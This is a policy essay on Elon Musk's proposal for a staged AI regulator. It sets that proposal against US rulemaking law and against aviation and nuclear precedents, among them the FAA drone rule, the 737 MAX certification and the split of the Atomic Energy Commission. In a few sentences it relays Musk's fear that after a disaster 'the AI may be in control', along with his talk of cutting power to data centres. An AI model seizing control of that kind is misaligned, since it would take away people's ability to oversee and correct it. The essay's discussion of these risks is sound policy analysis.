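# An AI regulator built in stages: learning first, then consulting industry, then proposing rules

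## The three-stage proposal and how US agencies make rules

Governments regulate most hazardous technologies through specialist agencies. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees aircraft, the Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines and medical devices, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. Each agency works under a statute, an act of Congress that sets its task and powers. It uses those powers to fill in the detail through rulemaking, the process of adopting legally binding rules. The United States has no such agency for artificial intelligence (AI). People who want one disagree about what it should do first, because the technology changes quickly and officials know less about it than the companies that build it.

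In April 2023, Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX and helped found the AI company OpenAI, proposed a regulator that would first gain insight into AI, then ask the industry for its opinion, and only then propose rules. This sequence is the three-stage model. In the first stage, the insight stage, a public body gathers knowledge of a technology through testing, reporting duties or expert study before it writes rules. Musk never defined this stage so precisely, and his accounts of it between 2017 and 2023 differ on who would do the learning and what powers they would have.

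### Musk's statements, 2017 to 2023

Musk made an early and detailed version of the argument on July 15, 2017, to a meeting of US state governors in Rhode Island. According to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, he said that governments normally create a regulatory agency only after many bad things have happened, the public has protested, and companies have opposed regulation for years. He thought this was bad but survivable for cars, aircraft, drugs and food, whose failures hurt some people without endangering society as a whole. But he considered AI a risk to civilisation, so he called for regulation that is "proactive" instead of "reactive", as Morris (2017) reported in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*.

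According to GeekWire, Musk wanted the federal government to set up a regulator straight away and have it quickly "gain insight" into the threat. Higgins, in *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement*, also reported that regulations would follow the insight, and quoted Musk's complaint that the government at the time lacked even that. Several governors doubted that anyone could regulate such a new industry. Musk replied that the first job would be to learn as much as possible, according to Futurism's *Elon Musk* (2017).

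Doug Ducey, then governor of Arizona, told Musk he was surprised to hear a call for regulations "before we know what we are dealing with". This was a little unfair to Musk, who wanted an agency to learn about AI before it made rules. But Ducey's worry fully applies to the statute needed to create the agency, because Congress has to write it before the agency has learned anything.

In the same talk, Musk argued that companies race to build AI because a rival that gets there first will crush them, so no company can risk slowing down alone. A regulator would tell all of them to pause until it was convinced that they could safely go ahead. That comes close to prior approval, where nobody may use or sell a product until a regulator has cleared it. A few weeks later, on a call with Tesla's investors, he sounded milder. Korosec (2017), in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*,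 printed his remarks in full. Musk said that a risk to the public deserves "at least insight from the government", which he distinguished from oversight, and that the government should understand what is going on and then decide which rules suit. He added that he did not want to stop AI development.

Elon Musk described the three stages in an interview with Tucker Carlson that Fox News broadcast in April 2023. Duffy and Maruf's *Elon Musk warns AI could cause ‘civilization destruction’* reports his view that a regulatory agency should begin as a group that first seeks insight into AI, "then solicits opinion from industry", and finally moves to "proposed rule-making". Musk expected the resulting rules to "probably, hopefully, be grudgingly accepted by the major players in AI", as PYMNTS quoted him. (Western Standard has "gradually" instead of "grudgingly", but "grudgingly" suits rules that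 burden companies.) Musk hoped the companies would accept the rules but did not make their acceptance a condition.

Musk cited aviation in the interview as a model for oversight in general. He said that nobody can launch a large rocket without the FAA, and that a launch licence takes approval from perhaps half a dozen or more federal agencies, plus state ones, according to RICentral's *Musk on AI regulation*, a repost of Fox News's report. PJ Media's *Elon Musk Pleads for AI Regulation in Tucker Carlson Interview* (2023) reproduces a CNBC summary that more specifically compares the three stages to the way the FAA has come to work with aviation companies. That comparison may be CNBC's rather than Musk's. Five months later, though, Musk himself predicted an agency "similar to the FAA or FCC" (the Federal Communications Commission).

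Fox News's report also shows how easily retellings can omit the insight stage. It described an agency that would begin by crowdsourcing regulatory proposals from the AI industry, a different plan that is much friendlier to the companies. Musk was about to join that industry himself. Associated Press' *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023) describes a Nevada filing that names him as director of X.AI Corp, a business formed on March 9, 2023, five weeks before the broadcast.

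Musk restated the sequence in September 2023, after a closed Senate meeting on AI, but changed the order. In the version reported in Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a ‘referee’*, a group first forms to understand the situation, then come proposed rules, "some objections from industry or whatever", a rough consensus, and finally law. Industry now comments after the rules are proposed, rather than before as in his April version. The order determines whether companies help frame the questions or respond to a text that officials have already written.

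Musk made his last statements of 2023 on the subject at the AI Safety Summit, an intergovernmental meeting that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. "You've got to start with insight before you do oversight", he told reporters (James 2023, *Elon Musk says AI Safety Summit aims to establish 'third-party referee'*). He wanted an independent referee able to observe the leading companies and raise the alarm. City A.M.'s *Elon Musk says AI one of the ‘biggest threats’ to humanity* has the longest version, in which "neutral third parties" supply the insight and rulemaking follows "in concert with the AI companies". The BBC's headline, *Elon Musk says it is too early to start regulating AI*, presented the remark as a case for waiting. The headline is accurate about rules but omits that he was asking for the referee at once.

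### What the proposal leaves open

Musk gave three different answers about who supplies the insight: a government agency in 2017, an unspecified "group" in April 2023, and neutral third parties at Bletchley. The difference matters because a government agency can hold legal powers and classified information, while an outside body may find it easier to hire experts. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, asked Musk on November 2 whether governments could build expertise fast enough. In the transcript that Skeptic published, Musk answered that AI was growing in capability at least fivefold a year and that government "isn't used to moving at that speed", but he did not say how it could move faster.

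He also did not say whether a company could refuse to give the regulator access. To observe what the leading developers are doing, the regulator would need to see unreleased models and internal test results, and the companies have commercial reasons to withhold both. If the insight stage depends on consent, the regulator will learn most from the companies with the least to hide. The question remains unsettled in Washington. In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order that created a voluntary programme for reviewing powerful models before release, and KEYT reported confusion inside the AI companies about which models it covered.

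Musk's favourite comparison for an AI regulator is a sports referee. At Bletchley he said that every sport has one, and that the way to find fair rules is to ask what all the teams would think fair. The teams here are the AI companies. The comparison gives no say to people who might lose work to AI or suffer from its failures, although Musk gave public safety as the reason for having a referee at all. The Senate meeting of September 2023 raised the same problem in practice. It brought Musk together behind closed doors with the heads of Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM. Two senators from opposite parties, Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley, objected to the arrangement, as Communications Daily's *Musk Backs AI Regulation; Warren, Hawley Criticize Closed AI Forum* (2023) reported.

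That meeting was the first of nine AI Insight Forums held in the autumn of 2023 by the Senate AI Working Group, a bipartisan team of senators, after three educational briefings that summer. The group published its conclusions in May 2024. According to Fortune (2024), the senators acknowledged a range of harms, proposed no specific regulation and passed the work to committees. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic". The senators may not have intended delay, but it looked that way because they had set no date or finding that would oblige anyone to go on to the next step. Musk's model also lacks such a requirement at the end of each stage.

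Musk's answers changed most on how to protect the public while the regulator is still learning. In 2017 he said regulators would hold the companies back until the regulators were satisfied. *Elon Musk warns of AI's impact on elections, calls for US oversight* (Halon, 2023) reports that in the Carlson interview he suggested the government should have a contingency plan for cutting power to AI data centres, but admitted he had no precise answer. By November 2023 he was telling Sunak that insight and the ability to alert the public would be "very powerful" even without firm rules or any means of enforcement. Sunak replied that he hoped to do better than that.

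This is in tension with Musk's reason for acting early. He told Carlson, in an interview quoted by National Review, that after a disaster "the AI may be in control". If that is the danger, a regulator that only watches and warns offers little protection during the period the staged model is meant to cover. The publicity argument works for harms that build slowly and that companies are ashamed of, but it is much weaker for sudden harms.

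### How a federal agency makes a rule

US rulemaking law already fills some of these gaps. The main law is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, under which agencies usually make rules through notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, answers the important ones and issues a final rule. Congress, presidents and courts have since added several more steps.

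An agency has no lawmaking power of its own, so Congress must pass a statute that authorises it to make rules and gives it some guidance. That guidance can be broad, because the Constitution requires only an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow, a test that the Supreme Court kept in 2025 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The Court has upheld an instruction to set air-quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health", so Congress could in principle tell an AI regulator to do little more than protect the public from serious harm.

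The agency then needs to learn enough to draft a rule. It may publish a request for information, or an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. An advance notice is an optional step in which the agency asks questions before it has drafted a rule. It might ask about the size of a hazard, the cost of a test or the definition of a term. Responses are voluntary and open to anyone.

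Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency may demand reports or carry out inspections only where a law authorises it. Even for voluntary questionnaires, the Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to get clearance from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or firms. Government regulations presume that a survey of a whole industry reaches ten, so an agency cannot count on an exemption for a small industry. An open request in the *Federal Register* needs no clearance, which is one reason agencies like it.

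Next, staff draft the rule and a preamble that explains it. If the rule is significant, for instance because it will affect the economy by more than $100 million a year, the agency sends the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a unit of the White House budget office. Under a 1993 executive order, that office can send a draft rule back to the agency, and it normally has up to 90 days to review one, but only ten working days to review an advance notice. Independent commissions, whose members the president traditionally could not dismiss at will, were exempt from this review until an executive order in February 2025 ended that exemption. A new AI commission would therefore probably answer to the White House on its rules, even if Congress meant it to be independent.

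The agency now publishes the proposed rule. The notice must cite the legal authority for the rule and give either its terms or a description of the subjects and issues involved. Since the 1970s, courts have also required agencies to disclose the technical data on which a proposal relies, so that outsiders can criticise it. An AI regulator that had learned of a model's dangers under a promise of confidentiality would have to show the public enough of that evidence to support its rule, or find other evidence.

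Any interested person may then send in written "data, views, or arguments". A competitor, a trade union, a foreign company or a student has the same right to comment as the largest firm in the field. The Act sets no minimum comment period, though presidents have asked agencies to allow 60 days in most cases. Agencies do not count comments as votes. A single letter that identifies a technical error matters more in law than 100,000 copies of a form letter, because the agency must respond to significant points but can ignore how many people make them.

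After reading the comments, the agency may adopt the rule, change it or drop it. A final rule must include a statement of its basis and purpose, and it must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. If the final version differs so much from the proposal that nobody could have anticipated it, the agency has to publish a new proposal and take comments again. Significant rules go back to the White House for a second review. Most rules take effect at least 30 days after publication. Congress can still cancel a rule by passing a joint resolution, which needs either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

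An agency may skip notice and comment for "good cause", where the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Courts read this exception narrowly, but in an emergency an agency can use it to issue a rule at once and take comments afterwards. The agency still needs a statute that covers the subject.

Finally, people affected by the rule can challenge it in court, where judges ask whether the agency acted arbitrarily. In the leading case, from 1983, the Supreme Court overturned the car safety regulator's decision to revoke a rule on automatic seat belts and airbags. The regulator had concluded that the automatic belts might not work well, but it had given no adequate reason for abandoning airbags too. An agency must look at the relevant data and connect its choice to the facts it found. In that sense American law already requires insight, but courts test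 for it only at the end of the process, by examining the agency's reasons.

Judges also ask whether the statute permits the rule at all. For forty years, under a case called *Chevron*, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The case concerned an insight measure. The government had required herring boat owners to pay for the observers who sailed with them to collect data on the catch, and the owners argued that the fisheries statute gave it no such power. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They may give weight to an agency's informed view, but they may not defer to it just because the statute is ambiguous.

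After *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an agency discretion by expressly granting it in a statute, for example by authorising the agency to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "reasonable". Judges then check only that the agency stayed within the limits and reasoned properly. If Congress told a new regulator to make rules for "frontier models" (the most capable general-purpose AI models) and said nothing more, a court would decide which models the phrase covers. If Congress also required the regulator to define the phrase and update the definition, the regulator would decide, within the statute's limits.

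Limits on vague statutes matter more for the three-stage model than for most regulation, because Congress would have to write the law before the insight stage has shown what the rules should contain. Before 2024, Congress could use vague language and trust the agency to work out its meaning as it learned. Now it has to foresee the kinds of power the agency may need and grant them in plain terms, or expect to legislate again after the insight stage. Vague language also carries more risk since *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, which requires an agency that claims authority over a question of vast economic or political importance to point to clear authorisation from Congress. Rules that could halt the release of a leading AI model would very likely raise such a question.

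### Where the three stages fall

| Musk's stage | Nearest step in US practice | Position in law |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining insight | Agency research, requests for information, studies for Congress | Optional unless a statute orders it; compulsory reports need statutory power |
| Asking industry | Advance notices, advisory committees, negotiated rulemaking, meetings with companies | Mostly optional; committees must have balanced membership and, as a rule, meet in public |
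| Proposing rules | Notice and comment | Compulsory for most binding rules, and open to any interested person |

Musk's third stage, proposing rules, is something US regulators already have to do. An agency that skipped the proposal would usually lose if its rule were challenged in court.

Consultation is nearly as routine, and the law provides for wider consultation than Musk proposed. Agencies commonly use advisory committees, which are groups of outsiders, often from industry, that give advice or draft recommendations for a rule. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, such a committee needs a public charter and a membership "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". It must announce its meetings and normally open them to the public, with exceptions for matters such as trade secrets and classified information. The Act applies to the executive branch but not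 to Congress, which is why the Senate could hold its forum in private. If an agency had convened the same executives to obtain their collective advice, it would ordinarily have had to balance the membership and admit the public. Officials also meet companies one at a time, which does not trigger these requirements.

Musk's hope for rules that the major companies would grudgingly accept also has a counterpart in negotiated rulemaking. Under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, an agency can gather representatives of the affected interests, usually no more than 25 people, to try to agree on the text of a proposed rule. Agreement must be unanimous unless the committee chooses another standard. The affected interests include more than the regulated firms, and the agency must still publish the proposed rule for public comment. In ordinary rulemaking, a rule's validity doesn't depend on the consent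 of the companies it binds.

Insight is the distinctive part of the three-stage model. Agencies have always studied a subject before regulating it, and Congress sometimes orders a study first, but agencies ordinarily study to support a rule that somebody already has in mind. No separate body does this work, it comes with no powers of its own, and it usually begins after the harm and outcry that Musk described in 2017. He proposed to make learning a task in its own right, for an institution that would exist before the disaster and might for some time have no rule in mind. The Administrative Procedure Act helps least with this stage. It lets anyone comment on a proposed rule and makes the agency explain the final one, but it gives a regulator no right of access to a company's models and does not limit how long officials may study.

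Outsiders have some ways to end the study stage. Congress can write a deadline into the statute, and a court can then order the agency to meet it. Without a deadline, any interested person may petition for a rule, and an agency that refuses has to give reasons. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Environmental Protection Agency had refused a petition to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, partly because of remaining uncertainty about climate change. The Supreme Court rejected that reason, holding that under the Clean Air Act the agency could decline on scientific grounds only if the uncertainty was so profound that it prevented a reasoned judgment about whether the gases endangered the public. The ruling depended on the Act's wording, which tied the duty to regulate to a finding of danger. An AI statute could contain a similar trigger. Musk's proposal does not mention one, and without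 it an agency could stay in the insight stage for as long as it liked.

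## Aviation: the model the proposal names

Americans had been flying aeroplanes for more than 22 years before Congress gave any federal agency the power to regulate civil aircraft. This makes aviation an awkward precedent for the three-stage model. Musk himself cited aircraft in 2017 as a case where regulation came only after harm.

### The first air rules, 1925 to 1927

Much of the learning took place in those 22 years, without a regulator. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a research body that Congress created in 1915, ran wind tunnels, published engineering data and urged Congress to regulate civil flying. The Army and the Post Office learned from operating their own aircraft. Several European governments had begun licensing pilots and aircraft soon after the First World War, so American officials could also study foreign rules.

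In September 1925 President Calvin Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow to study aviation. His immediate concern was military, because a Navy airship had just crashed and an Army officer, Billy Mitchell, had publicly accused his superiors of criminal negligence. The Morrow Board heard about a hundred witnesses, reported within three months and recommended, among other things, a civil aviation bureau in the Commerce Department. Coolidge sent the report to Congress with his full support, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*, and signed the Air Commerce Act on May 20, 1926. In *Bonfires to Beacons*, which Eno quotes, the historian Nick Komons credited the Act mostly to Coolidge's political skill.

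The industry also wanted the law, for business reasons. People with commercial interests in flying pressed the government for safety standards, according to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a biography of the first federal air regulator. Anyone could buy a war-surplus aeroplane and sell rides in it, and each crash frightened passengers, lenders and insurers away from careful operators as well as reckless ones. A federal licence would help careful operators distinguish themselves from the reckless ones.

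MacCracken was a Chicago lawyer and former military flying instructor who had helped to write the Act and had sat on the board of the National Aeronautical Association. He took office in August 1926. On December 6 he hired the first federal aviation inspector, Ralph Lockwood. Lockwood went straight to work on the draft rules, according to the FAA. The rules took effect on December 31, a little over seven months after Coolidge signed the Act. A second FAA biography, *William P MacCracken Jr*, traces the rules to "many conferences" with pilots, operators, manufacturers, the Army, the Navy and the Post Office, but does not list insurers or passengers. The Administrative Procedure Act came twenty years later, so officials could choose whom to meet and did not have to publish a proposal for everyone else.

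The rules required licences for aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce, for their pilots and for the mechanics who repaired them. Owners and pilots who applied on time could keep flying until July 1, 1927, while they waited for a decision, and the government held off all penalties until March 22, the FAA notes. By that date, officials had also amended some sections of the rules, and a modern agency could rarely make such changes in twelve weeks. The Department of Commerce's *Air Commerce Regulations* (1927) marks the amended sections with a star.

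Study, consultation and rules came in roughly the order Musk describes. But Congress created the regulator near the end of the learning stage, and gave it licensing powers from the start. Congress also settled the regulator's access to technical information, which Musk leaves open. Under the *1926 Air Commerce Act*, the Secretary of Commerce could demand full details of a new aircraft's design, and the calculations behind it, before registering the aircraft.

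MacCracken's later career shows a danger in consulting an industry through its largest firms. In 1930, after he had returned to private practice, the Postmaster General asked him to chair meetings with the big airlines about who should receive airmail routes. Most of the contracts went to three companies. Smaller operators complained of favouritism, a Senate committee investigated, and Congress held MacCracken in contempt when he refused to testify. The government cancelled all the contracts in 1934. The affair concerned public money rather than safety rules, but it is an early case of what critics now call regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favour the industry it oversees.

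Congress kept reorganising air regulation after disasters. It created the FAA in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard.

### How the FAA consults the industry today

The FAA often asks the industry for advice before it proposes a rule. Congress has given it unusual freedom to do so by exempting its aviation rulemaking committees from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires balanced membership and open meetings. *The Federal Aviation Administration Rulemaking and Federal Advisory Committees Manual* (2024) sets out the procedure.

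An FAA office drafts a charter, which typically lasts 24 months, setting out the committee's task, deadlines and membership. After an internal council reviews the charter and the head of the FAA signs it, the office chooses the member organisations, which can include companies, universities, public-interest groups and associations of local governments. The office does not have to advertise the places. Under the manual, members should represent a balance of viewpoints, but the FAA judges for itself whether they do.

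An FAA official and at least one industry representative co-chair the committee. The industry chair drafts the agendas and runs the meetings, which are closed to the public and don't require minutes. Members serve without pay and normally cover their own costs, which is easier for Amazon than for a small advocacy group. They are supposed to represent their organisations' views and keep their constituents informed, which must be hard when they may not show those constituents drafts of the report.

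The committee delivers a report that records its recommendations and any dissent. The report can include draft rule text if the FAA asks for it. The FAA may adopt the advice, change it or ignore it. The official who co-chairs the committee should warn members about recommendations the agency is unlikely to accept. The FAA decides when to release the report, ideally within 90 days. Any rule that follows must still go through notice and comment.

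The manual instructs the sponsoring office to agree on a basic policy direction, such as whether it wants a regulation or only guidance, before the FAA issues the charter. The agency is therefore expected to have learned something before it consults the industry. The manual also describes the committee's purpose as obtaining "first-hand information and insight from those parties most affected". For the FAA, consulting the industry is one of the main ways to gain insight, so Musk's first two stages overlap.

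### One rule from committee to White House: drones beyond sight

Since 2016, FAA rules have let people fly small drones commercially as long as the operator or an observer can see the aircraft. To fly farther, an operator needs a waiver or some other special approval. Delivery companies and power utilities want to fly long distances routinely, with one person overseeing many drones. This is difficult because a pilot in an aeroplane avoids other aircraft partly by looking out of the window, and a drone has nobody on board to do that.

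The FAA spent about five years studying drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) through waivers and trial programmes before it chartered an aviation rulemaking committee (ARC) in June 2021. The committee first met on June 24 and had six months to do its work, which the FAA later extended by three. The BVLOS ARC's *Final Report* (2022) came out on March 10. It contained more than 70 recommendations, by NBAA's (2025) count, and draft text for a new Part 108 of the air regulations.

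The most disputed recommendations concerned right of way. Existing rules decide which aircraft must yield largely by how easily each can manoeuvre, and all pilots must see and avoid others. The committee proposed that below 400 feet drones should yield to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position electronically, but have right of way over those that do not. Within 100 feet of a structure, drones would have right of way over all crewed aircraft. Wing (2022), a drone delivery company with a seat on the committee, argued that the safest approach was for all aircraft to be able to detect one another, using equipment already common in aviation.

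Of the 86 voting members, 44 agreed with the report as written and 20 agreed with comments. Ten dissented, four abstained and eight did not vote. Six of the dissenters came from established aviation: Airbus, the airline pilots' union, and associations of aerospace manufacturers, private pilots, small-aircraft makers and helicopter operators. Three more were civil liberties groups, and the last was the company Praxis Aerospace Concepts. All four abstentions came from associations of state and local governments, whose residents would live under the flight paths.

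The civil liberties groups' complaint, unlike the pilots', was that the report treated privacy practices as voluntary. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued in its *Letter of dissent to BVLOS UAS ARC Report of February 25 2022* (2022) that non-binding principles would neither protect the public nor give operators a real incentive to comply.

A three-quarters majority is hard to interpret without knowing who was invited. EAA, an association of recreational pilots and aircraft builders, was not invited, and described the membership as heavily weighted towards commercial drone interests. The private pilots' association, AOPA (2025), complained that the committee's industry leaders all came from the drone community and routinely dismissed other views. The report lists the industry co-chairs as representatives of Amazon and the air-ambulance company Air Methods, but AOPA says that the Air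 Methods representative had represented Xcel Energy, a utility that uses drones, for most of her time on the committee. AOPA overstates the opposition from crewed aviation when it calls it universal, because the air traffic controllers' union and the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent research group, both accepted the report as written.

The FAA published its proposed rule on August 7, 2025, almost three and a half years after the committee reported. The rule kept the central idea that crewed aircraft must generally broadcast their position or yield to drones, but made exceptions near airports and heliports, in the controlled airspace around larger airports, and over the most densely populated areas. AOPA objected that pilots can't yield to something they can't see. It cited a 2017 study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, whose researchers estimated that a pilot had well under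 a 10 per cent chance of spotting a drone of the size hobbyists fly. AOPA wanted drones to carry equipment that detects every aircraft, everywhere, and their operators to pay for it as newcomers to the airspace.

That is a strong objection. The committee had included people who could have supplied the same evidence in 2021, and AOPA had already made much of its case in its March 2022 dissent. But the FAA was free to prefer the majority's view, and the dispute returned when the agency asked for public comments. It received nearly 3,100, more than half of them about right of way, according to AirData, a drone software company. In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments on that question for two weeks.

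Deadlines have not made the process quick. In 2024 Congress ordered the FAA to publish a proposal within four months, and the agency published it almost eleven months late. President Trump then set a deadline of February 1, 2026 for the final rule, which was also missed (DroneXL, 2026). The FAA sent the rule to the White House on July 10, according to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026). It was still there on December 3, four days before Congress's deadline for the final rule, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The committee's work took less than nine months of the five and a half years.

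### Boeing's part in certifying the 737 MAX

The FAA also relies on companies for facts about particular aircraft, a practice as old as federal air regulation. The 1926 Act let the government accept reports from "properly qualified persons employed by the manufacturers". Today the FAA authorises companies to run units whose employees check and approve designs on the agency's behalf. Boeing pays the employees in its unit, but they act for the FAA when they make a finding. At the time of the MAX crashes, Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw their work.

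Boeing began selling the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus model. Its larger engines sat farther forward than those of older 737s and changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing therefore added software, known as MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically when a sensor showed it pointing too high. The software relied on only one of the aircraft's two such sensors. Boeing expected pilots to recognise and correct a misfire within seconds, so it rated the hazard too low to require a second sensor.

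During testing in 2016, Boeing changed the software so that it could operate at low speeds and move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times as far as before. Some FAA test pilots knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. At Boeing's request, the FAA agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual, and it certified the aircraft in March 2017.

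On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor set off the software on a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. The FAA warned pilots about the fault and told them how to respond. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people, for a total of 346 deaths.

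Other countries grounded the MAX first. The FAA followed on March 13 with an emergency order, which temporarily stops or restricts a product without first making a rule, and kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months. After the first crash, the FAA already had this power and an alarming estimate of the risk, but no rule required it to ground an aircraft when an estimate passed a given level. A three-stage AI regulator could have the same weakness even if its insight stage worked well.

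A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about the software to judge independently whether Boeing's safety work was adequate. The House transportation committee, which investigated for 18 months, blamed Boeing's mistaken technical assumptions and secrecy as well as "grossly insufficient" FAA oversight. It also published an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39 per cent of the responding employees who acted for the FAA said they perceived undue pressure. Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate more work, through a law that took effect 24 days before the Lion Air crash.

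Congress changed course in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without the pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf and assign these employees advisers from its own staff. Managers who put improper pressure on them face fines. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates decisions on critical design features.

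In the 2020 law, Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers. The agency's acting head had told senators in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take roughly 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. He had an interest in defending the system, but few outsiders know a new aircraft as well as the people who designed it. To limit the harm from this dependence, the law requires companies to disclose what they know and protects employees who raise problems.

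### What separate accident investigation adds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the United States a source of knowledge about air safety independent of both the airlines and the FAA. It investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot make rules or fine anyone.

Congress separated these jobs because the Commerce Department had a conflict of interest: it both ran the airways and investigated crashes on them. In 1935 Senator Bronson Cutting died in an airliner crash in Missouri. The department's investigators blamed the airline, while a Senate committee put much of the blame on the department's own navigation aids. Congress set up a separate Air Safety Board in 1938. The NTSB dates from 1967 and has been fully independent of the Transportation Department since 1975.

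The NTSB can compel testimony and documents. It invites manufacturers and airlines to join the fact-finding, because it needs their engineers, but excludes them from deciding the probable cause. It does not let lawyers or insurers take part. People suing for damages cannot use its conclusions as evidence, which gives witnesses less reason to hold back. When the NTSB sends the FAA a recommendation, the Transportation Department must reply within 90 days and explain any refusal.

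Some recommendations then feed into the consultation process. In 2009 the NTSB, a body outside the FAA, pointed out that two FAA guidance documents on airline maintenance followed contradictory principles. The FAA's *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee-New Task* (2013) assigned the problem to the agency's permanent advisory committee, through which the industry helped to address it.

In the MAX case, the NTSB assisted the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators and issued its own recommendations in September 2019. It found that when Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would react to the software misfiring, it left out the many simultaneous alarms that the two crews faced. Before the crashes, neither Boeing nor the FAA had caught this flaw in the evidence behind the certificate.

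An independent investigator can also find warnings in data that the regulator already holds. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, and 67 people died. Within six weeks the NTSB had used existing records to count more than 15,000 times since late 2021 that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other around the airport. The FAA could have done this count before the collision.

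Accident investigation normally begins after somebody has been hurt. Aviation partly makes up for this with a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976 so that pilots and controllers can report mistakes without going directly to their regulator. The drone committee recommended the same kind of voluntary reporting for drones.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Air safety officials can usually tell when they have failed, because a crash has a date, a place and a wreck. Flight recorders preserve what the aircraft and crew did. Engineers can also set numerical targets: FAA guidance calls for a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The MAX shows that such figures can be wrong when the assumptions behind them are wrong, but investigators were able to find the bad assumption. AI developers can keep records of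 what their systems do, so an AI version of the NTSB would often have evidence to work with. It would have more trouble with harms that spread slowly through many users, and regulators don't yet have a unit like the flight hour for comparing the safety of different models. The agency also couldn't learn much from investigating accidents if the first serious one were the loss of control that Musk fears.

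Companies also have a weaker interest in safety in AI than in aviation. Airlines and manufacturers lose customers when any airliner crashes, which is largely why their predecessors asked for regulation in the 1920s, but competition with Airbus still helped push Boeing to hide a problem. AI developers have some of the same incentive, since a disaster at one company could bring strict rules for all. But many of the people whom AI might harm are not their customers, and developers fear losing a race to their rivals. The drone rule is the closer parallel, because the companies that would gain from routine flights had different interests from the private pilots and residents who would bear much of the risk, and the committee's majority favoured the companies.

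The difference in speed is harder to overcome. The drone committee reported in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the final rule was still unpublished in early December 2026. A rule about particular AI models would be obsolete by then, since those models would have been replaced several times.

Aviation can tolerate slow rulemaking because aircraft need approval before they fly, and the FAA can ground them afterwards. The old restrictions stayed in force during the years officials spent on the drone rule, so the delay mainly hurt companies that wanted to fly drones. (The FAA has much less power over passenger safety in private spaceflight, where Congress has restricted the rules it can make.) AI companies in the United States can generally release a model without a licence. If a new regulator only gathered information at first, companies could keep releasing models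 in the meantime, and the public would bear the risk of delay.

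## Nuclear reactors and medical devices: approval before use

A regulator can move that risk onto the companies by requiring approval before anyone uses a product. In the United States, nobody may build or run a commercial nuclear reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and no company may sell a new kind of heart valve until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. Both agencies also consult standing committees of outside experts. Both systems have had serious gaps, though. The first nuclear regulator also had to promote the industry, and Congress let thousands of medical devices stay on sale while the FDA worked out which needed full approval.

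### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run an atomic programme that was then a government monopoly and mostly made weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies and made the AEC responsible for both encouraging them to build reactors and protecting the public from radiation. According to the NRC's *History*, the AEC tried to ensure safety without imposing requirements heavy enough to hold back the new industry.

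Having the AEC both promote and regulate nuclear power had one advantage. Its laboratories had designed and run reactors for years, so it knew more about the technology than most of the companies that applied to it, whereas an AI regulator would start out knowing less. But the AEC also needed those companies to succeed, and a commissioner who refused a licence slowed down a programme that Congress had told him to speed up.

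The AEC tried to separate the jobs internally. It put regulation under a separate director in 1961 and moved the regulatory staff to another site in 1963, but both sides still answered to the same commissioners. Over the next decade the agency lost standing with Congress and the public. One of the worst disputes was over emergency cooling, the system that floods a reactor's core with water if a main pipe breaks. The AEC's hearings on it ran for more than a hundred days in 1972 and 1973, and experts from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the agency's safety criteria.

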